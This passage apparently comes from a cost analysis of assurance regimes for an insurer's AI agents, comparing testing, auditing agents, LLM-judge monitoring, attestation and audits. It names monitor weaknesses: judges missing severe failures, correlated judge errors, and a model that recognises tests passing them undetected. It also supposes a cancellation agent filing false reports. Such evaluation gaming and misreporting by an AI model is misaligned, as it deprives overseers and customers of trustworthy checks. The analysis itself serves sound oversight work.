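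Auditors must disclose that they checked only a sample, but mainly to the client. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that India's accreditation board uses to check certifying bodies, lists what ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires in an audit report, including a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample. The insurer receives that report, while its customers usually see only the certificate.

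### Testing every version

The closest published match to an insurance conversation is TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline customers' requests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median computing cost of $0.44 per task, with costs from $0.01 to $3.61 depending on the model and the software around it. Running 3,000 tests on each version means 15.6 million tests a year, which would cost $6.9 million at the median price, $156,000 at the lowest and $56 million at the highest.

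Harder tasks cost more to test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent tests, many of them involving programming or science, or about $1.84 per test.

Judging the answers adds little to the cost. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports prices for AI models that check other agents' work as it happens, and the commercial ones cost $0.24 to $3.69 per 1,000 calls. At Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $1.83, one call per test would cost $29,000 a year. People would also spend about an hour per version reviewing the flagged answers, which adds $260,000 and brings the total to $7.2 million.

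Testing costs little compared with running the agents. Each version gets 3,000 test conversations and then about 70,000 real ones. If a test conversation costs the same as a real one, testing adds 4.3% to the computing bill, whatever the price per conversation. At $0.44 each, the insurer would already be spending $161 million a year on real conversations.

Hardware attestation looks less cheap in the same comparison. The lowest overhead in the earlier measurements was 2.9%. If the price of every conversation rose by that much, the insurer would pay another $4.7 million a year.

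The insurer can save most of the testing cost by sorting its updates by risk. If it runs 3,000 tests on each of the 520 high-risk updates and 100 on each of the other 4,680, it runs about 2 million tests in total. With judging and review, this costs $930,000, 87% less than testing every version in full.

Giving low-risk updates a shorter test lets some bad versions through. Suppose 104 versions a year fail in 0.2% of conversations, twice the limit, and 21 of them come from updates that someone classed as low-risk. A full test would reveal a failure in almost all of those 21. A test of 100 conversations has only a 15% chance of revealing a failure in each one, so about 18 would reach customers.

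Ndzomga tried to save money another way, by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable. The method could help the insurer choose between two models, but it is of little use for checking a limit of 1 in 1,000, because few questions would fall in the 30% to 70% range.

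It may be better to spend a little on checking the questions. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent audited benchmark tasks for about $0.60 each. At that price, checking one agent's 3,000 questions costs $1,800. If unchecked, one question with a wrong reference answer could raise a false alarm in all 26 of the agent's versions that year.

### Auditing agents and live monitoring

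Meridian Labs warns only of a "non-trivial API spend" for a full Petri run of more than 170 scenarios, but the cost can be estimated from token counts. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 717,000 tokens for a Petri run of eight scenarios in *When No Benchmark Exists*. The auditor model used 65% of them because it processes the growing conversation again at every step.

At the Claude Opus 4.7 prices in *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, that comes to $0.30 to $0.58 per scenario, depending on how much the target writes, so a run of 170 scenarios would cost $50 to $100. Conversations at Petri's default settings may be longer, so $200 is a safer assumption. (A simpler audit can cost far less. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that questioned a finetuned model for about 24 turns cost roughly $1.) Someone also has to read the worst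 transcripts, which adds $200 if it takes half a day. Auditing the 520 high-risk versions at $400 each would cost about $210,000.

One run may not be enough to compare versions. Gautam and colleagues built a scoring tool, SimpleAudit, that rates models from 0 to 100. For models with normal safety training, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9. To notice a drop of five points, the insurer would need several runs, at $200 each. It would also have to keep the same auditor and judge models, because changing either affected the scores. Gautam and colleagues rule out using their scores to certify a system.

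With live monitoring, human review costs far more than computing. One judge call for each of the 365 million conversations costs about $670,000 at the Haiku price. The judge flags about 10,800 conversations a day, and checking them takes 131,000 hours a year, or $6.6 million. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers instead of 1%, the checking would cost $1.1 million, so a judge that accurate would be worth buying even at several times the Haiku price.

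A cheaper judge can also miss more failures. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, the smallest model rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as no failure at all, while two larger models did so about 10% of the time. They compared the models' ratings with GPT-5's rather than with people's, and GPT-5 contradicted its own ratings in about 4% of such cases. How often these judges miss failures that a person would recognise is therefore unknown.

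### Deep audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit of a frontier AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Nobody has published a price for a deep audit of a company like the insurer, so this comparison assumes $300,000, which is probably high for a team of 30. The auditors would interview most of the team and follow a handful of agents from design to complaints.

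The insurer also relies on an audit of the company that developed its model. That audit may cost more, but it serves all of the developer's customers. If the developer has 10,000 business customers, a $1 million audit costs $100 per customer.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Versions examined in a year | What it sees of their behaviour | Yearly cost | Cost of one more agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
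| Checklist, once per agent | 200 (3.8%) | Nothing directly | $160,000 | $800 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 15 in the first year (0.29%) | A few records | $30,000 plus staff time | Little, unless it needs more people |
| 3,000 tests on every version | 5,200 (100%) | 15.6 million test conversations | $7.2 million | $36,000 |
| Tests sorted by risk | 520 in full, 4,680 briefly | 2 million test conversations | $930,000 | $4,700 |
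| Auditing agent on high-risk updates | 520 (10%) | 88,000 test conversations | $210,000 | $1,000 |
| Live monitoring | 5,200, but only after release | 365 million real conversations | $7.2 million | $36,000 |
| Hardware attestation | 5,200 (100%) | Nothing, since it only identifies the version | $4.7 million | $23,000 |
| Deep audit of the company | A handful | Interviews, records and some tests | $300,000 | Little |

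The regimes also differ in how long their results hold and how often they are wrong:

| Regime | A result holds for | False passes | False alarms | Whom a customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Until an answer changes | Unknown | Unknown | The staff who fill it in |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years, with yearly visits | Unknown | Unknown | The certifying body and its accreditor |
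| 3,000 tests | One version | 9% for a version just over the limit | 70% for a version at half the limit | Whoever writes the questions |
| Auditing agent | One version | 42% to 65% of planted faults, unknown for natural ones | Unknown | Whoever writes the seed instructions |
| Live monitoring | The conversations already judged | 20% of failures (assumed) | 93% of flags, before people check them | Whoever keeps the logs |
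| Hardware attestation | As long as the fingerprint matches | Unknown | Unknown | The chip's manufacturer |
| Deep audit | Six months to a year for governance | Unknown | Unknown | The auditors, and staff who supply the records |

The figures for the 3,000 tests are calculated, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that a version passes only if reviewers confirm zero failures and that the tests resemble real conversations. The range for auditing agents comes from AuditBench.

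Nobody has measured either error rate for checklists, certificates or deep audits of AI systems. The nearest figure for human auditors comes from Gujarat's factories, where 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as legal. AI auditors may do better or worse. An auditing agent's published failure rate is not a good reason to prefer a certificate, whose failure rate is unknown.

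### Three failures

Suppose first that the insurer has no procedure for switching off an agent that starts to misinform customers. A checklist would find this in minutes if it has an item about it, and a certifying body would probably notice when it reviews the documents. All 15.6 million tests would miss it because they only cover what the agents say. Live monitoring might show wrong answers continuing for days after the first flag, but someone would still have to ask why nobody stopped the agent. A deep audit would find the gap when the auditors asked three people who is allowed to switch the agent off and each gave a different answer.

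The second failure is a rare harmful answer. One customer in 200 mentions a smell of gas, and in 1% of those conversations the claims agent tells the customer to photograph the damage before leaving the house. That is one conversation in 20,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the agent could meet the criterion and still cause a death. A checklist or certificate would almost certainly miss the fault. Three thousand ordinary tests have a 14% chance of including such an answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 60,000 tests and cost $26,000. If someone thinks to test for gas leaks, 300 tests about them also give a 95% chance, for $132.

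Live monitoring doesn't need anyone to think of gas leaks in advance, but the judge must be instructed to look for dangerous advice in general. A judge that only compares answers with the policy documents would pass this answer, because the policy does call for photographs. With the broader instruction, the judge would flag the first case after about five days on average, when at least one customer has already received the advice.

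The third failure appears only with certain users. When the claims agent rejects a claim, it tells 90% of customers who write fluent English that they have a right to appeal, but only 60% of those who don't. Tests that staff write in fluent English can't show the difference, and the judge may pass each conversation because every sentence in it is true. The insurer has to compare groups to find the fault. It could run 100 rejected claims twice, once in fluent English and once in broken English. This would cost $88, and a gap of 30 percentage points would be obvious.

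This comparison again depends on someone choosing the right groups. They can draw on an impact assessment, like the earlier example that listed customers with poor English, or on customer interviews, which are part of Kim and colleagues' process. If the agent treats a few particular people differently, as in the Transluce study, tests with invented customers won't reveal it, and there may be too few real conversations to compare.

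### A sensible combination

No single regime finds all three failures, and the cheap ones find different things from the expensive ones. The insurer should therefore use the cheap ones everywhere and concentrate the expensive ones on the agents that can do the most damage. Suppose 20 of its agents can make payments:

| Part | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A checklist for each agent, including an impact assessment | $160,000 |
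| 3,000 tests for high-risk updates and 100 for the others | $930,000 |
| A second firm, which the insurer does not choose, repeats a fifth of the high-risk tests | $140,000 |
| An auditing agent on high-risk updates | $210,000 |
| Hardware attestation for the 20 payment agents | $470,000 |
| A judge on every conversation, with people checking all flags from the payment agents and a tenth of the others | $1,920,000 |
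| People reading 100 unflagged conversations a day | $60,000 |
| A deep audit of the company | $300,000 |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | $30,000 |
| Total | About $4.2 million |

This costs less than either full testing or full monitoring alone, at a little over one cent per conversation. If money is short, the certificate is the easiest part to drop, unless customers insist on it, because the deep audit checks many of the same things. Attestation can also wait if the insurer trusts its supplier. Reviewing unflagged conversations is worth keeping because it is the only routine check on the judge, even though it would reveal only about seven missed failures a year. If reviewers found 50 instead, the insurer would know that its monitoring was failing.

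Findings from each part should also shape the others. When monitoring turns up the gas answer, someone should write 300 tests about gas leaks and run them on every agent that deals with homes. When the deep audit shows that nobody is responsible for the policy database, someone should add an item on this to the checklist.

The combination would still miss a good deal. One of the 18 bad versions that pass the short test gives about 140 wrong answers in its two weeks of use. The judge flags 112 of them, and reviewers, who check a tenth of the flags, confirm about 11. An agent exactly at the limit would produce about six confirmed errors. If all 180 agents in this group were at the limit, chance alone would push about five of them to 11 or more every two weeks. The insurer would have reason to investigate, but the next version would be in use before the insurer was sure that this one was bad.

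Mistakes that several parts share are worse. If the tests and the monitoring use the same judge model, a bad answer that it wrongly accepts before release will get past it again afterwards. The insurer can reduce this risk by using judges from two companies, although both may have learned to make similar mistakes. A model that recognises tests could pass both the 3,000 questions and the auditing agent, and only monitoring could then detect the problem.

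The cancellation agent's false reports would probably go undetected as well. None of the nine parts in the table compares reported cancellations with what customers asked for, and someone would have to know about the problem before adding that check.
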